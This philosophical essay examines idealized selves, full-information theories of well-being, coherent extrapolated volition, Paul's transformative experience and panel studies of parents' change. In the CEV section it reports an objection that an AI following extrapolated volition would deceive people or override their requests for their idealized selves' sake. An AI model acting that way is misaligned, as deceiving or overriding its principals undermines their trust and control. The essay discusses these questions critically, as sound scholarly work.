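# Transformative experience and whether an idealized self still speaks for the actual person

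## What does it mean to act on what a person would want if they knew better?

People often want things that they would not want if they knew more. Many philosophers of well-being, and some researchers who design AI systems, therefore consider what a person would want after learning the relevant facts and thinking them over, rather than just what the person asks for. An *idealization* is a specified change to what someone knows or how they reflect, such as more information, more time to think or fewer errors of reasoning, and the *idealized self* is the hypothetical person who results. The method is appealing when the missing fact is small, but it is harder to defend when learning would change what the person cares about. This happens in what the philosopher L. A. Paul calls a transformative experience, which teaches a person something they could not learn without it and also changes their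 core preferences. Common examples are becoming a parent and converting to a religion. If ideal reflection changes people that deeply, the idealized self may be someone the actual person would not recognize, with different wishes.

### Fred and the two boxes

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced the idea with an example. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. A helper who knows this and gives him box A has done what he asked, yet hardly seems to have helped him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B even while he picks box A.

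There are four ways to describe what went wrong. Fred would be disappointed with box A and happier with box B. He would later wish he had chosen differently. He wanted the box with the diamond all along, and named box A only because he guessed wrong. Had he known where the diamond was, he would have asked for box B. All four descriptions favor box B here, so a helper need not choose between them, but they are not equivalent. Fred would feel disappointment and regret only later, whereas he wants the diamond now. If opening box A somehow gave him a taste for empty boxes, he would regret nothing, and a helper who considered only regret would see no mistake.

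The case is also easy because Fred already has the desire that box B would satisfy. Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, uses the similar example of a person with an undiscovered cherry allergy who craves cherry pie. He argues that a theory of well-being may not need idealized desires, because eating the pie would frustrate many desires the person actually has, such as not to feel sick and to go on a hike. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives a different kind of example, in which someone who has never tasted pineapple has no desire for it but would love it. Here the tasting creates the desire, and Sobel trusts the new desire because the person has formed it with an accurate understanding of what eating pineapple is like.

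Yudkowsky also imagines Fred deciding to kill a man named Steve, on the grounds that Steve hurts people and somebody must stop him. In fact, Fred hates Steve and has made up this justification. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he hated less, he would reject the plan and be horrified at his earlier self. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. This time the idealization changes Fred's feelings as well as his beliefs, though in a direction he approves of.

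*Endorsement* here means a person's approval of an outcome, a desire or a change in themselves, as distinct from merely wanting it. Fred, for example, wants Steve dead but does not endorse that desire. The distinction owes much to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. *Recommended Selves* (2026) quotes him as saying that a person who identifies with a desire in making a decision "constitutes himself".

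Endorsement always comes from somebody at some time, however, and it matters who and when. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), which deals with AI systems that influence their users' preferences, defines "reflective endorsement" from the end of the process. Write τ for the course that events take and θ_T for the person's final state of preference. The measure is then

J_refl(τ) = D_refl(τ; θ_T),

where D_refl is the person's dissatisfaction with τ, judged from θ_T. A low value means that the person stands by what happened. Taken alone, this measure would give a good score to a course of events that turned someone into a person who likes the result, whatever that person would have said at the start.

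The distance between a person and his idealized self can be much greater. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and the question for him is what the code of a friendly AI should look like. To answer it, he would need years of teaching, new skills, answers to moral questions he does not yet know how to ask, and perhaps a better brain. He would come to reject many of his people's beliefs. Different future Freds would probably write different programs, and Yudkowsky wonders whether today's Fred would recognize any of those men. If the later Fred has also raised children, buried friends and come to admire a way of life he used to despise, does he still speak for the hunter-gatherer?

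A learned Fred plausibly speaks for today's Fred on some matters. Today's Fred, a hunter-gatherer, does not know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but as Yudkowsky points out, he would not want anyone to build a machine that filled the solar system with paperclips. A learned Fred who vetoes that machine is acting on a wish that today's Fred already has in some form. It is much less clear that he speaks for today's Fred when he recommends his own new tastes and ideals. Yudkowsky grades such cases by "distance", roughly how hard it would be to explain the wish to the present person.

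### A person's good as informed desire

Philosophers had worked on a closely related problem for more than a century. According to a *full information account*, what is good for a person is what they would want for themselves if fully informed. Sobel counts Henry Sidgwick, Richard Brandt, John Rawls, Peter Railton and several others among those who endorsed or developed such accounts, though Heathwood notes that Sidgwick formulated the view without finally accepting it. Rawls identified a person's good with the plan of life they would choose after careful reflection on the facts, including what it would be like to carry out each plan. Brandt wrote of "rational desire", and Railton drew on Brandt's work.

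The oldest of these discussions, Sidgwick's *Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, already addresses the problem that a choice can change what a person wants. Sidgwick begins with a man who drinks champagne that he knows will disagree with him. The man foresees the consequences but does not feel them in advance, so his desire is a poor guide to his good. Sidgwick rejects later regret as a test of such choices, because some conduct alters people's desires and leaves them preferring a lesser good to a greater one. A man may live and die "the life of a contented pig" and never regret it. Sidgwick instead defines a man's future good as what he would *now* desire if he accurately foresaw, and fully imagined, the consequences of every course open to him. This definition prevents desires altered by a choice from determining whether the choice was good. It also requires that the man can imagine,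 before choosing, what each of those lives would be like.

Another difficulty is that what a fully informed person would want for himself may not benefit the actual person. Heathwood cites James Griffin's example of caviar. Griffin would want caviar if his palate were fully educated, but serving it to him as he is would do him no favor. Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) avoids this problem by making the idealized self an adviser. This adviser, A+, is an actual person, A, given complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and flawless reasoning about means and ends. What matters is what A+ would want A to want if A+ were to find himself in A's condition and circumstances, not what A+ wants for himself. For instance, A+ needs no more information, but he may well want A to seek some.

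Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveler in a foreign country who feels miserable and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this, and also knows how unappealing Lonnie would find clear fluids, but would still want Lonnie to drink them. In "Facts and Values", another 1986 article, Railton gave the definition that later writers usually cite. As Shemmer (2011) quotes it in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, an individual's good consists in "what he would want himself to want, or to pursue", if he considered his present situation with full and vivid information about himself and his circumstances, and made no cognitive errors or mistakes in fitting means to ends.

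Railton thinks the facts about Lonnie's body and situation, not the adviser's wish, make the fluids good for Lonnie. Those facts also explain why Lonnie-Plus would want what he wants. On this view A+ is something like a measuring instrument, and instruments can disturb what they measure. Railton concedes in a footnote that giving a person so much information may alter the psychology one hoped to read. He responds that theorists need a "perturbation theory" and some caution, but that the problem is not by itself a reason for skepticism about a person's interests.

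### What coherent extrapolated volition adds

Railton was defining what it is for something to be good for someone, while Yudkowsky needed a goal for a very powerful AI. He proposed *coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV), in which the AI would act on what humanity would want if a series of conditions held. He stated these conditions in admittedly poetic terms.

Some of the conditions describe changes to people. They would know more, as when Fred learns where the diamond is. They would think faster, which includes thinking better. For example, someone who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks would find a simpler way if they had another week to plan. They would be more the people they wished they were, like Fred without his hatred. And they would have "grown up farther together", because people form their views with other people and Yudkowsky did not want to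 extrapolate what each would become alone in a padded cell.

The remaining conditions govern how the AI would use the results. It would act where the extrapolation converges, and leave options open where the future depends on decisions people have not yet made. It would act where people's wishes cohere, though a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. It would extrapolate people as they wish, counting only the desires they would want counted. It would also interpret the outcome as they wish, which leaves room for the procedure to rewrite or replace itself.

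A later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, reduces the changes made to each person to three: more knowledge, consideration of more arguments, and better self-knowledge with some added self-control. It presents the idea as an extension of ordinary help, such as bringing lemonade to a friend who asked for orange juice when there is only lemonade in the refrigerator.

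Bringing lemonade doesn't change the friend's aims, but CEV as a whole changes what a person cares about, because the person becomes more who they wished to be and grows up for longer among other people who are also changing. Yudkowsky gives people a say over which of their desires count, but this depends on what they *would* want counted, in a procedure that has to be consistent under reflection. The reflective self therefore partly controls the check that is supposed to limit its influence.

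In recent work on AI alignment, *Positive Alignment* (2026) treats coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as a precursor but does not assume that human flourishing has a coherent endpoint to extrapolate. *Position* (2026) objects that CEV is "volitional all the way down", so an AI following it would deceive people if it concluded that idealized humanity would approve of some well-meant deception.

Companies still use milder idealizations in the guidance they write for their AI models. A *principal* is the person an agent, human or AI, acts for and whose endorsement it answers to. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for those whose instructions Anthropic's model Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. It accepts a user's reliance on Claude where the person "would endorse [it] on reflection", but warns Claude against assuming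 too much about what a user "really" wants. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) likewise calls for models that understand people's intentions and values well enough to use judgment where instructions do not cover the case.

### Three senses of "the same person"

The learned Fred could be "the same person" as the Fred of the two boxes in several senses. One is *numerical identity*, which means being one individual rather than two similar ones. A woman of sixty is the same individual as the child she once was, even if they have little in common, whereas identical twins are two individuals.

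Someone who says "he's not the same person since the war" usually means that few direct links of memory, intention and value connect the man to his earlier self. Such links make up *psychological connectedness*, which comes in degrees. Shemmer describes an objection to full information accounts that relies on this idea. In it, an uneducated laborer's idealized self has learned mathematics and loves proving theorems, but that love seems to have little to do with what makes a good life for the laborer.

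Another issue is *authority*, or whether one self's wishes can settle what should be done for another self. Shemmer imagines that a man's fully informed self undergoes a religious conversion that the evidence permits but does not require, and wants the actual man to follow. Even after the actual man learns of this wish, it may be unreasonable for him to convert.

Whether an idealized self is identical to or connected with the actual person does not by itself settle whether it has authority over her. Sidgwick's contented pig is the same man who made the earlier choices, but his contentment does not prove that he chose well. Someone with a power of attorney can have authority over a patient's affairs despite being a different person with different tastes. Connie Rosati, a critic of full information accounts, considers a person who replies that the informed adviser is "not really her". Shemmer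 reports that Rosati was unsure how much this reply achieves, since a person might accept the adviser's verdict anyway if it addressed the concerns that made her want a better-informed view. She might also not care. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati, gives the case of a person without empathy who hears what an empathetic version of herself would want for her and is not moved by it.

An AI's designer has to decide whether the idealized self has authority over the actual person, because the AI must do something when the principal's request conflicts with the idealized self's wish. Yudkowsky treats this conflict differently in different settings. Between friends, if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", since people extrapolate badly and like to meddle. But he doesn't think it would help Fred to give him a genie that explains why a wish is dangerous and then grants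 it when Fred angrily insists, even though the protest is again Fred's own. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a study of people whose moral judgments shifted over time, examines the same problem of which of a person's preferences an AI should be aligned to, and finds no answer that doesn't depend on why the preferences changed.

Identity and connectedness may still bear on that decision, depending on where the idealized self's authority comes from. If its wishes count because they are the person's own, it matters a great deal whether the idealized self is that person, since otherwise the AI is obeying a stranger. If they count because they develop out of the person's present concerns, connectedness matters more, and their authority could weaken as the connections weaken. If they count only because the idealized self knows more, a well-informed stranger might do just as well. Shemmer suspects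 that defenders of the adviser model rely on sameness for another reason, which is that they hope a person will feel some good will toward a hypothetical counterpart. He compares an adviser without good will to a man who wants his neighbor to clean their shared path more often. The man's desire reveals little about what is good for the neighbor, and Shemmer argues that the adviser's desires may reveal as little about what is good for the actual person.

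## What makes an experience transformative, and why does that trouble rational choice?

Sidgwick's definition of a person's good requires that the person can fully imagine, before choosing, each life open to them. L. A. Paul argues that for some of the most important choices, nobody can do this. Someone who has never had a child does not know what having one would be like for them, so they have no sound way to value it. Having the child may also change the preferences they would use to judge the result. Paul writes about how ordinary people make decisions, but the same difficulty arises for any theory that measures a person's good by comparing lives they have not led.

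### Learning what an experience is like

Paul calls an experience *epistemically transformative* when it teaches someone what something is like and only that experience could teach it. Her model is Mary, a scientist in a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary has spent her life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned everything science can teach about light, the eye and the brain. When she leaves the room and sees something red, she still learns what seeing red is like. Jackson used the case to argue that some facts are not physical. *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (Paul 2015) sets that dispute aside and relies only on the point that Mary, while still in the room, cannot tell whether seeing red will delight or frighten her, or how strongly.

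David Lewis had made a similar point about Vegemite, the Australian yeast spread. He had never tasted it, and wrote that no lessons, however thorough, could teach him what it was like. In *What Experience Teaches*, Lewis (1988) argued that people who have had an experience gain the ability to remember, imagine and recognize it, rather than learning a new fact. Paul's argument works whether or not he was right about this, since a person who lacks the ability cannot use it to judge a future life.

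An experience is *personally transformative* when it changes someone's core preferences, values or sense of who they are. A first taste of Vegemite teaches someone what it tastes like but rarely changes them in this way. A transformative experience does both. Besides parenthood and religious conversion, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* lists war, bereavement and falling in love among the candidates. Love is an unusual case because it can transform people gradually. Coffee with a new acquaintance doesn't transform anyone, and neither does the dinner that follows, but after thirty years together a couple may hardly recognize the people they used to be.

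### Decisions too big for decision theory

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit came to the problem earlier, through the question of how preferences change. In *Opting*, a short summary from the mid-1980s, she proposed that standard decision theory works mainly for medium-sized decisions. Her later article, *Big Decisions* (2006), compares the theory to Newtonian physics, which holds for medium-sized objects but breaks down at the scale of particles and of outer space. Choosing between two identical cans of soup is too small a decision for the theory, because the shopper has no reason to prefer either can and just picks one.

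King Edward VIII made what Ullmann-Margalit calls a big decision when he gave up the British throne for the woman he loved. Such decisions are "core-affecting", meaning that they change the beliefs and desires a person reasons from, and they are hard or impossible to reverse. Ullmann-Margalit concluded that nobody can make them rationally, if that means choosing the best option by a stable set of preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that people can still make them reasonably. For example, a couple unsure about marriage might live together first, which makes the break with their old lives smaller and leaves a way back.

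Paul's argument adds the problem of missing knowledge to that of changing preferences. She is also more hopeful, because she thinks people can choose a transformative experience rationally if they choose it for the right reason.

### Vampires and parents

Paul (2014), in *Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of her book *Transformative Experience*, imagines a one-time offer to become a vampire through a single painless bite. The new vampire would gain immortal strength and new senses, but would need to drink blood and avoid the sun. The person's friends, who used to have much in common with them, have all accepted. They report that they love it, that modern vampires only drink the blood of cows and chickens, and that they can't explain to a human what it's like. Their enthusiasm gives the last human in the group some evidence, but it reflects the preferences of vampires, which that person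 does not have.

Paul thinks several real choices have this structure. In one, a man who was born deaf and has built much of his life around the Deaf community is considering a cochlear implant. He doesn't know what hearing is like, and once he can hear he may live very differently. Her main example is a couple deciding whether to have their first child.

Paul starts from how rational choice normally works. A person lists the possible outcomes of each option, estimates how valuable and how probable each one is, multiplies the two, and takes the option with the highest total. Rough estimates are good enough. A couple deciding whether to have a child usually want to know what each life would be like for them. Paul calls the value that depends on what a life is like *subjective value*. It includes pleasure and pain, but also the person's beliefs, emotions and desires, which are part of what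 it is like to live their life.

She then argues that nobody can know what having a child of their own is like until they have one. Parents go through intense events, from pregnancy and birth to the first sight of the child and months of exhaustion, and hormonal changes affect fathers as well as mothers. Looking after a niece teaches someone how to change a diaper but does not produce the same attachment. A description helps only people who have already experienced something similar. The couple therefore cannot justifiably assign even an approximate value to parenthood. They might guess correctly, but Paul thinks that would not make their choice rational. The same problem applies to a couple who decide to remain childless because of what they imagine parenthood would be like.

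Choosing rationally is even harder when the experience may also change a person's preferences. A woman might correctly judge that by her present standards she would dislike being a mother, then have a child and come to value motherhood above everything else. She could also change in the other direction.

Paul's argument still allows that some people can rationally have children, and Rushton, in *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience*, quotes her warning against concluding otherwise. Paul accepts that people may choose for reasons unrelated to what parenthood feels like, as they did when they needed an heir or more hands on the farm. She doubts that such reasons can usually settle the matter today, because life with the child may be so good or so bad that it outweighs them.

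### Where the numbers come from

A small example shows how much of this is a problem of calculation. Suppose a person's familiar life is worth 5 to them, and a new life would turn out to be worth either 10 or 0. Let p be the probability that it is worth 10. The new life has the higher expected value if

10p + 0(1 − p) > 5, that is, if p > 1/2.

If p is 0.7, the new life has an expected value of 7, so they should choose it. Decision theorists also have rules for people who cannot estimate p. A cautious person can compare the worst outcomes and keep the 5, while an optimist can compare the best ones and try for the 10.

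The calculation requires someone to supply the 10, the 0 and p. Paul points out that even the cautious and optimistic rules need values for the outcomes. A diner in a Midwestern restaurant can use these rules to choose between a plain steak and an unusual seafood dish, having eaten good and bad seafood before, but a visitor to Australia who has never tasted anything like Vegemite cannot use them to decide whether to try it. Labeling the outcomes "delicious" and "disgusting" doesn't help, Paul says, because the visitor would need to know how delicious or how disgusting. The earlier example supports her point, because if the bad version of the new life were worth −20 instead of 0, p would have to exceed 5/6, and a probability of 0.7 would give an expected value of only 1.

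Pettigrew, in *Transformative experience and decision theory*, replies that people can treat their own future utilities as one more fact about which they are uncertain. (A utility is a number for how much someone values an outcome.) In the usual model, a state of the world S specifies things like whether a coin lands heads. Pettigrew makes each state more detailed, so that it also specifies which of several possible utility functions, u₁, u₂ and so on, the person has. The value of doing A in such a state is then

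u(A ∧ S ∧ my utility function is uᵢ) = uᵢ(A ∧ S).

In the example, "the new life would be worth 10 to me" and "it would be worth 0 to me" become two states of the world, like rain and sunshine. The person can list these states using only numbers, without knowing what the new life feels like. The probabilities come from evidence. Pettigrew imagines a survey in which 70% of a large random sample value being a parent highly and 30% place a low value on it. Someone from the same population who knows nothing else might reasonably be 70% confident that they would value it highly.

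This moves the difficulty to choosing the right sample. The philosopher Sarah Moss, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, imagines that half of the people who go through childbirth call it miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who plans to decline one, or isn't sure, can't simply use the 50% figure. Parents may differ in many other ways that nobody has yet measured. This limits what one person can learn from surveys, but it looks like the ordinary problem of applying statistics to individuals, which doctors face with every drug and which doesn't stop them from prescribing.

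Averaging the utilities also faces a more technical objection. A utility function shows how strong a person's preferences are relative to one another, but its zero and unit are arbitrary, like those of Celsius and Fahrenheit. The person therefore needs a common scale to average a 10 from one possible utility function with a 0 from another. As Marcus Arvan explains in the International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2020), Yoaav Isaacs objects that Pettigrew's model averages across functions without a well-defined way to do so, and Paul raises a similar problem about comparing one person's preferences before and after a change. The problem didn't arise in the worked example because all its numbers were assumed to be on one scale.

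### Whose decision is it?

Paul objects to relying on surveys mainly because the resulting choice would not be authentic. People want to decide for themselves, from their own point of view, and she compares someone who simply follows the data with someone who obeys a moral code they have never made their own. Pettigrew thinks the comparison fails. If he learned that the parents in the survey had wildly different tastes from his in every other part of life, he would stop relying on their answers. He is therefore using other people's reports to learn about himself rather than deferring to the majority.

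Paul describes Sally, who has always thought a child would make her happy but decides against having one purely because the evidence suggests she would be better off without. Anne has always expected to be miserable as a mother, but has a child because, in her imagined world, the statistics favor it. Paul finds both decisions bizarre, and she also considers the actual evidence on parents' well-being too mixed to settle the question. Bykvist (2015) disagrees about Sally in *Transformative Experience*, a review of Paul's book. Bykvist argues that if Sally wanted a child because she thought it would make her happy, and she now learns that it probably wouldn't, she is pursuing her own aim when she changes her mind.

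Bykvist seems right about Sally. Anne's case is harder if the statistics are favorable because motherhood gives people new preferences. She could then expect to end up content, but she might not want to become content in that way. Paul (2019) makes this point in *Reply to Symposiasts* using the example of a frontal lobotomy. Even if everyone who has had one seems very happy afterward, and experts predict that the next patient will be happy too, that is no reason to have one. Similarly, when vampires praise being vampires, they tell a human how he would feel after the bite, and he may reasonably ask why that should matter to him now.

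By this time Paul grants that expert advice can fill the gap in the calculation, but she says people still won't know what they are choosing. Someone can tell a man who has been blind from birth that green would be his favorite color, but he still won't know what green looks like. This matters to her because big choices involve losses. The man may get around less well at first if he gains sight, and a woman with a thriving career may earn less after having a child. Knowing what the new life is like would help them understand why those losses were worth accepting. It is reasonable to want that understanding, but a person can choose rationally without it.

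### How much does a person need to know?

Other critics doubt that parenthood is as mysterious as Paul suggests. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa's *Expecting the Unexpected* (2015) argues that people can estimate the value of an experience they have never had, partly from its resemblance to others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports their example of a mystery box. Everyone who looks inside has a good experience that they cannot describe, and it would still be sensible to look. The example separates knowing what an experience is like from knowing how good it is, which Paul's argument conflates.

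Elizabeth Harman suggests that someone who has helped to raise a much younger sibling already knows something about being a parent. Sharadin (2015) argues that reasonable expectations about how a life would feel are enough for a rational choice. Graduate students considering parenthood, for example, already know what it is like to be short of sleep and money. Amy Kind adds that imagination comes in degrees, so someone with a good imagination might start from an evening of babysitting and build up to imagining parenthood.

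Paul can reply that if Harman learned enough from raising a sibling, then raising the sibling was her transformative experience and having a child later would not be. This keeps the definition intact, but it means that whether parenthood is epistemically transformative depends on the parent. Paul remains skeptical about imagination. She invites doubters to tell a veteran that they know what fighting in Vietnam was like because they have seen a graphic film about it. She says that films and novels help people sympathize but that an "epistemic wall" remains.

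The veteran would be right to object, but someone deciding whether to enlist may not need to know everything he knows. According to Bykvist, Paul concedes in the book's afterword that probably only some of the felt features of an experience matter to its value. If those include devotion to someone vulnerable, strong attachment and lack of sleep, many childless people have already experienced them. Bykvist wonders how much of the original argument would then remain. I think probably not much would for parenthood. The argument is more persuasive for a new sense, such as hearing, because nothing in the person's past is similar enough to help them imagine it.

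### Does it matter so much how a life feels?

Bykvist also questions the idea of subjective value. If an experience has value for a person because they respond to it in a certain way, they only need to predict that response to know its value. A human who knew they would enjoy being a vampire could know that it would have subjective value for them, even with no idea what it is like. Paul sometimes suggests that sheer intensity adds value. Bykvist finds this hard to believe, since the intense taste of an extremely bitter fruit doesn't make it good for someone who finds it disgusting.

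Others think that people do not, or should not, base these decisions mainly on how the outcomes would feel. John Campbell argues that people usually decide by their values, and the International Encyclopedia of Ethics cites an empirical study by Kevin Reuter and Michael Messerli in which subjective value played only a minor role. Antti Kauppinen holds that a person should choose something objectively valuable that builds on their past efforts and fits their commitments. Sometimes the alternative is bad enough to settle the decision. Rachel McKinnon gives the example of a severely depressed trans person at risk of suicide, who can rationally transition without knowing what life afterward will be like.

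Paul answers that unknown feelings might still outweigh everything else, and Villiger's (2024) survey of the debate, *Transformative Experience*, defends her on this point. But the defense is weak if its only claim is that the feelings *might* be overwhelming. Almost any decision might have an overwhelming result, and people ordinarily ask how likely that is. A couple with some evidence about how often parents are overwhelmed, whether by good feelings or bad ones, can include the possibility in their estimate. Without such evidence, they have no particular reason to think the possibility favors either choice.

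One could also give up the ideal behind Paul's argument, that people should shape themselves through informed personal choices. Paul presents this ideal as a belief of modern, affluent Western culture and concludes that nobody can fully live up to it. Arvan recommends cultivating resilience instead, so that people can cope with lives they could not plan. Some decision theorists never accepted the picture of deliberation that Paul relies on. They treat utilities as a summary of a person's preferences, so the person does not need to look inward for a number to assign to parenthood before deciding. Villiger notes that, on this view, a choice can be rational as long as the preferences are consistent. This answers Paul's challenge to the theory but does not help someone who does not yet know what they prefer.

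### Choosing in order to find out

Paul's own solution is for the person to stop asking how good life as a vampire or a parent would be, and to ask whether they want to discover what it is like and who they would become. She argues that discovery is valuable in itself, whether the experience turns out well or badly. A person can judge how much they care about discovery before having the experience, so the choice can still be both rational and authentic. Paul says that someone who declines may be choosing to keep the life and the self they already have, even if they would have been happier as a parent, so they aren't necessarily timid or confused.

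It is an attractive description of why some people take up a new life, but it doesn't easily replace the estimate it was supposed to avoid. Suppose the person in the worked example gives discovery a value of 3, on top of whatever the new life is worth. They should then choose the new life if

10p + 3 > 5, that is, if p > 1/5.

They still need p unless they value discovery at more than 5, since the new life may be worth nothing. If the bad version were worth −20, they would have to value discovery at more than 25. Villiger reports the same objection in general terms. If unknown feelings can outweigh moral and practical reasons, Paul must explain why they can't also outweigh the value of discovery. He adds that if this value lies in how discovery feels, the person can't know it in advance either.

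The proposal to base such choices on the value of discovery doesn't suit people who care little for discovery, and Bykvist says he is one of them. It also doesn't distinguish between two new lives, such as joining the army and becoming a doctor, when both would be full of discoveries. And a child might reasonably hope that its parents had some other motive for having it. *Choosing to be changed* objects that the proposal, taken as the only basis for such a choice, overlooks moral reasons and the person's practical identity, meaning roughly the roles and commitments they live by.

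Agnes Callard's alternative explains more about why someone would pick one new life over another. In her account, people often work toward a value they only partly grasp. A beginner who wants to appreciate wine can't yet taste what an expert tastes, but has some idea that there is something worth learning, and this provisional reason can guide their practice. Callard thinks prospective parents do something similar when they spend years considering the decision and learning what they can. Ruth Chang gives the will a larger role. She argues that when a person's existing reasons don't settle the matter, they can commit to one option and thereby become someone who has more reason to take it.

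### Missing knowledge and changed preferences

Evidence can fill much of the gap in what people know. A prospective parent can ask other parents, look for those who resemble them, and compare what they hear with attachments they have already felt. Someone who has never heard a sound can do less of this. They may still learn how other people valued gaining their hearing, but if they choose on that basis, they will choose without knowing what hearing is like. Whether that is a failure depends on how much they care about the kind of authenticity Paul describes.

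Evidence cannot settle a conflict between old and new preferences. Suppose a woman knows exactly how parenthood would feel and how it would change her. Today she rates her present life at 5 and life as a parent at 3. As a parent she would rate parenthood at 10 and her old life at 2, and we can grant that both sets of ratings use the same scale. She has no probabilities left to estimate, but her present preferences favor remaining childless, while the preferences she would have as a parent favor having the child. Pettigrew gives a similar case, in which a person adopts a child and comes to value time with family over time with friends. He treats this case separately from the problem of unknown utilities.

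Rachael Briggs points out that shifting preferences troubled decision theorists before anyone spoke of transformative experience, and that preferences can shift without one. Bykvist likewise concludes that the serious problem is the change in people's deepest values, not their ignorance of exactly how the new life would feel. A fully informed adviser could give the woman both sets of numbers and explain how having a child would take her from one to the other, but she would still need a reason to act on one set rather than the other.

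## How much do such experiences change people, and can anyone foresee it?

The woman who rates life as a parent at 3 before she has a child and at 10 afterward is an invented example. To find out whether real parents change that much, researchers have to measure the same people before and after a birth and compare them with people who had no child in the same years, because adults' personalities shift with age anyway. Parents' own descriptions suggest great change. *Parental Identity Development Processes as Predictors of Personal Growth* (2026) calls parenthood "undoubtedly one of the most significant and transformative experiences in adult life" and cites research that links it to a stronger sense of meaning. Before-and-after measurements show much less change.

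### Parents before and after a first child

Most of these studies use the Big Five personality traits (agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability, extraversion and openness). Psychologists had a reason to expect parents to change. The social investment principle holds that people who take on a responsible role start to behave more responsibly, and that this behavior in time becomes part of their character. *Personality trait development during the transition to parenthood* (van Scheppingen, Jackson and colleagues, 2016) tested this by comparing a representative sample of first-time parents with nonparents. The parents did not gain more emotional stability, agreeableness or conscientiousness than the nonparents. *Testing the Social Investment Principle Around Childbirth* (Asselmann and Specht, 2021) also found little sign of such maturing among 19,875 people in a German household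 panel (a survey that returns to the same people for years).

*Life events and personality trait change* (Haehner, Krämer and colleagues, 2025) analyzed seven panel studies from Australia, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States, with 196,256 participants. Each panel had measured personality at least three times. The paper used control groups for ten events, including childbirth, marriage, divorce and retirement. Averaged over the events, traits changed by 0.05 standard deviations. For a trait that follows a bell curve, that would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 52nd percentile. An earlier meta-analysis, *Life events and personality change* (Bühler and colleagues, 2024), combined 44 studies with 121,187 participants and also found small effects. One of the larger effects was a drop in openness of 0.18 standard deviations after marriage.

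Paul's argument, however, is about core preferences and values rather than personality traits, and a mother can care about entirely new things while being just as conscientious as before. Wehner and colleagues (2021), in *Stability and change in major life goals during the transition to parenthood*, came closer to measuring these by asking 248 first-time parents and 294 people in relationships without children how important various goals were to them. The goals fell into six groups: achievement, power, variation, affiliation, altruism and intimacy. The Dutch participants answered six weeks before the expected birth and again a year after it, according to PsyPost's *Mothers are less likely to endorse status-related life goals*.

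The average importance of the goals hardly changed. People who cared more than others about achievement generally still did a year later, and each person's goals stayed in much the same order of importance. It is therefore unlikely that many parents changed greatly but in opposite directions, leaving the average the same. The study may still have missed some change, because people could already have rearranged their goals around the child by late pregnancy.

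Other attitudes shift a little. PsyPost's *New research sheds light on parenthood's impact on abortion views* describes a study that followed people from before they had children until afterward. Their support for elective abortion kept growing after they became parents, but at only 75% of the earlier rate, while their support for abortion in traumatic circumstances stopped growing. Milfont, Poortinga and Sibley (2020), in *Does having children increase environmental concern?*, note limited empirical support for the common belief that parents come to care more about the environment. Self-esteem seems to change more noticeably. Bleidorn, Buyukcan-Tetik and colleagues, in *Stability and change in self-esteem during the transition to parenthood*, followed 187 newlywed couples for five years and found that it dropped in the year after a first birth, especially among mothers, and then declined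 further.

Many parents say that having a child changed them completely. Some of them may be attributing to the child changes that would have happened anyway. Mangelsdorf, Eid and Luhmann (2018) reviewed research on personal growth after major life events, good and bad. In most of the studies with a control group, people who had experienced the event did not differ significantly from people who had not.

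The questionnaires may also be too coarse. Someone who gives close relationships the highest rating before a birth can't rate them any higher afterward, even though the child now at the center of her life did not exist when she first answered. Her broad values are the same, but she would choose differently about nearly everything, from where to live to what she would risk her life for. The studies are therefore good evidence that parenthood does not usually give people a new character, but much weaker evidence about attachment to a particular child, which is what parents tend to talk about.

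### People who change in opposite directions

A small average change can result from many people barely changing or from large changes in opposite directions. For example, if half of all new parents gained half a standard deviation in conscientiousness and the other half lost as much, the average change would be zero. Younger and older parents may differ in a similar way. Adlershof's *HU-Studie*, a German summary of Asselmann and Specht's work, reports that people who became parents late were less conscientious after the birth than before, unlike young parents. It suggests that this may be because young parents suddenly have to take on responsibility, while older ones are already established and can afford to work less.

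The clearest example of people changing in opposite directions comes from students. In *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017) measured personality and values in 155 American college students twice, a year apart, and in 203 graduating seniors before and after they left college. On most measures the average change was close to zero, but about half of each sample had improved and about half had declined by a similar amount. Higher scores counted as improvement because a separate group of people had said they would be pleased by an increase in all five personality traits and almost all the values.

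Some of that movement is measurement error, because people who answer the same questionnaire twice, even two weeks apart, rarely give identical answers. To show that an event changes people in different directions, researchers would have to find that changes vary more among people who went through it than among people who did not. The students had no comparison group, so their results illustrate how an average can mislead but don't measure how much graduating changed them.

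### What happens to converts

There is less evidence on religious conversion. Researchers can recruit expectant couples a few weeks before the due date, but they have no comparable way to find people who are about to convert. Conversions are also probably rare in ordinary panel studies. In the eight panels behind *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, church attendance changed even less over the lifespan than personality did.

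Psychologists have learned much from converts' own accounts, including those of Tolstoy and Bunyan. In *Defining Transformative Experiences*, Chirico and colleagues (2022) describe conversion as a change in a person's core identity and cite evidence that personality changes with it, but say several questions about its causes and effects remain open. They also cite William James's distinction between sudden conversions and those that build up "piece by piece". Gradual conversions are especially hard to study because no single date separates before from after.

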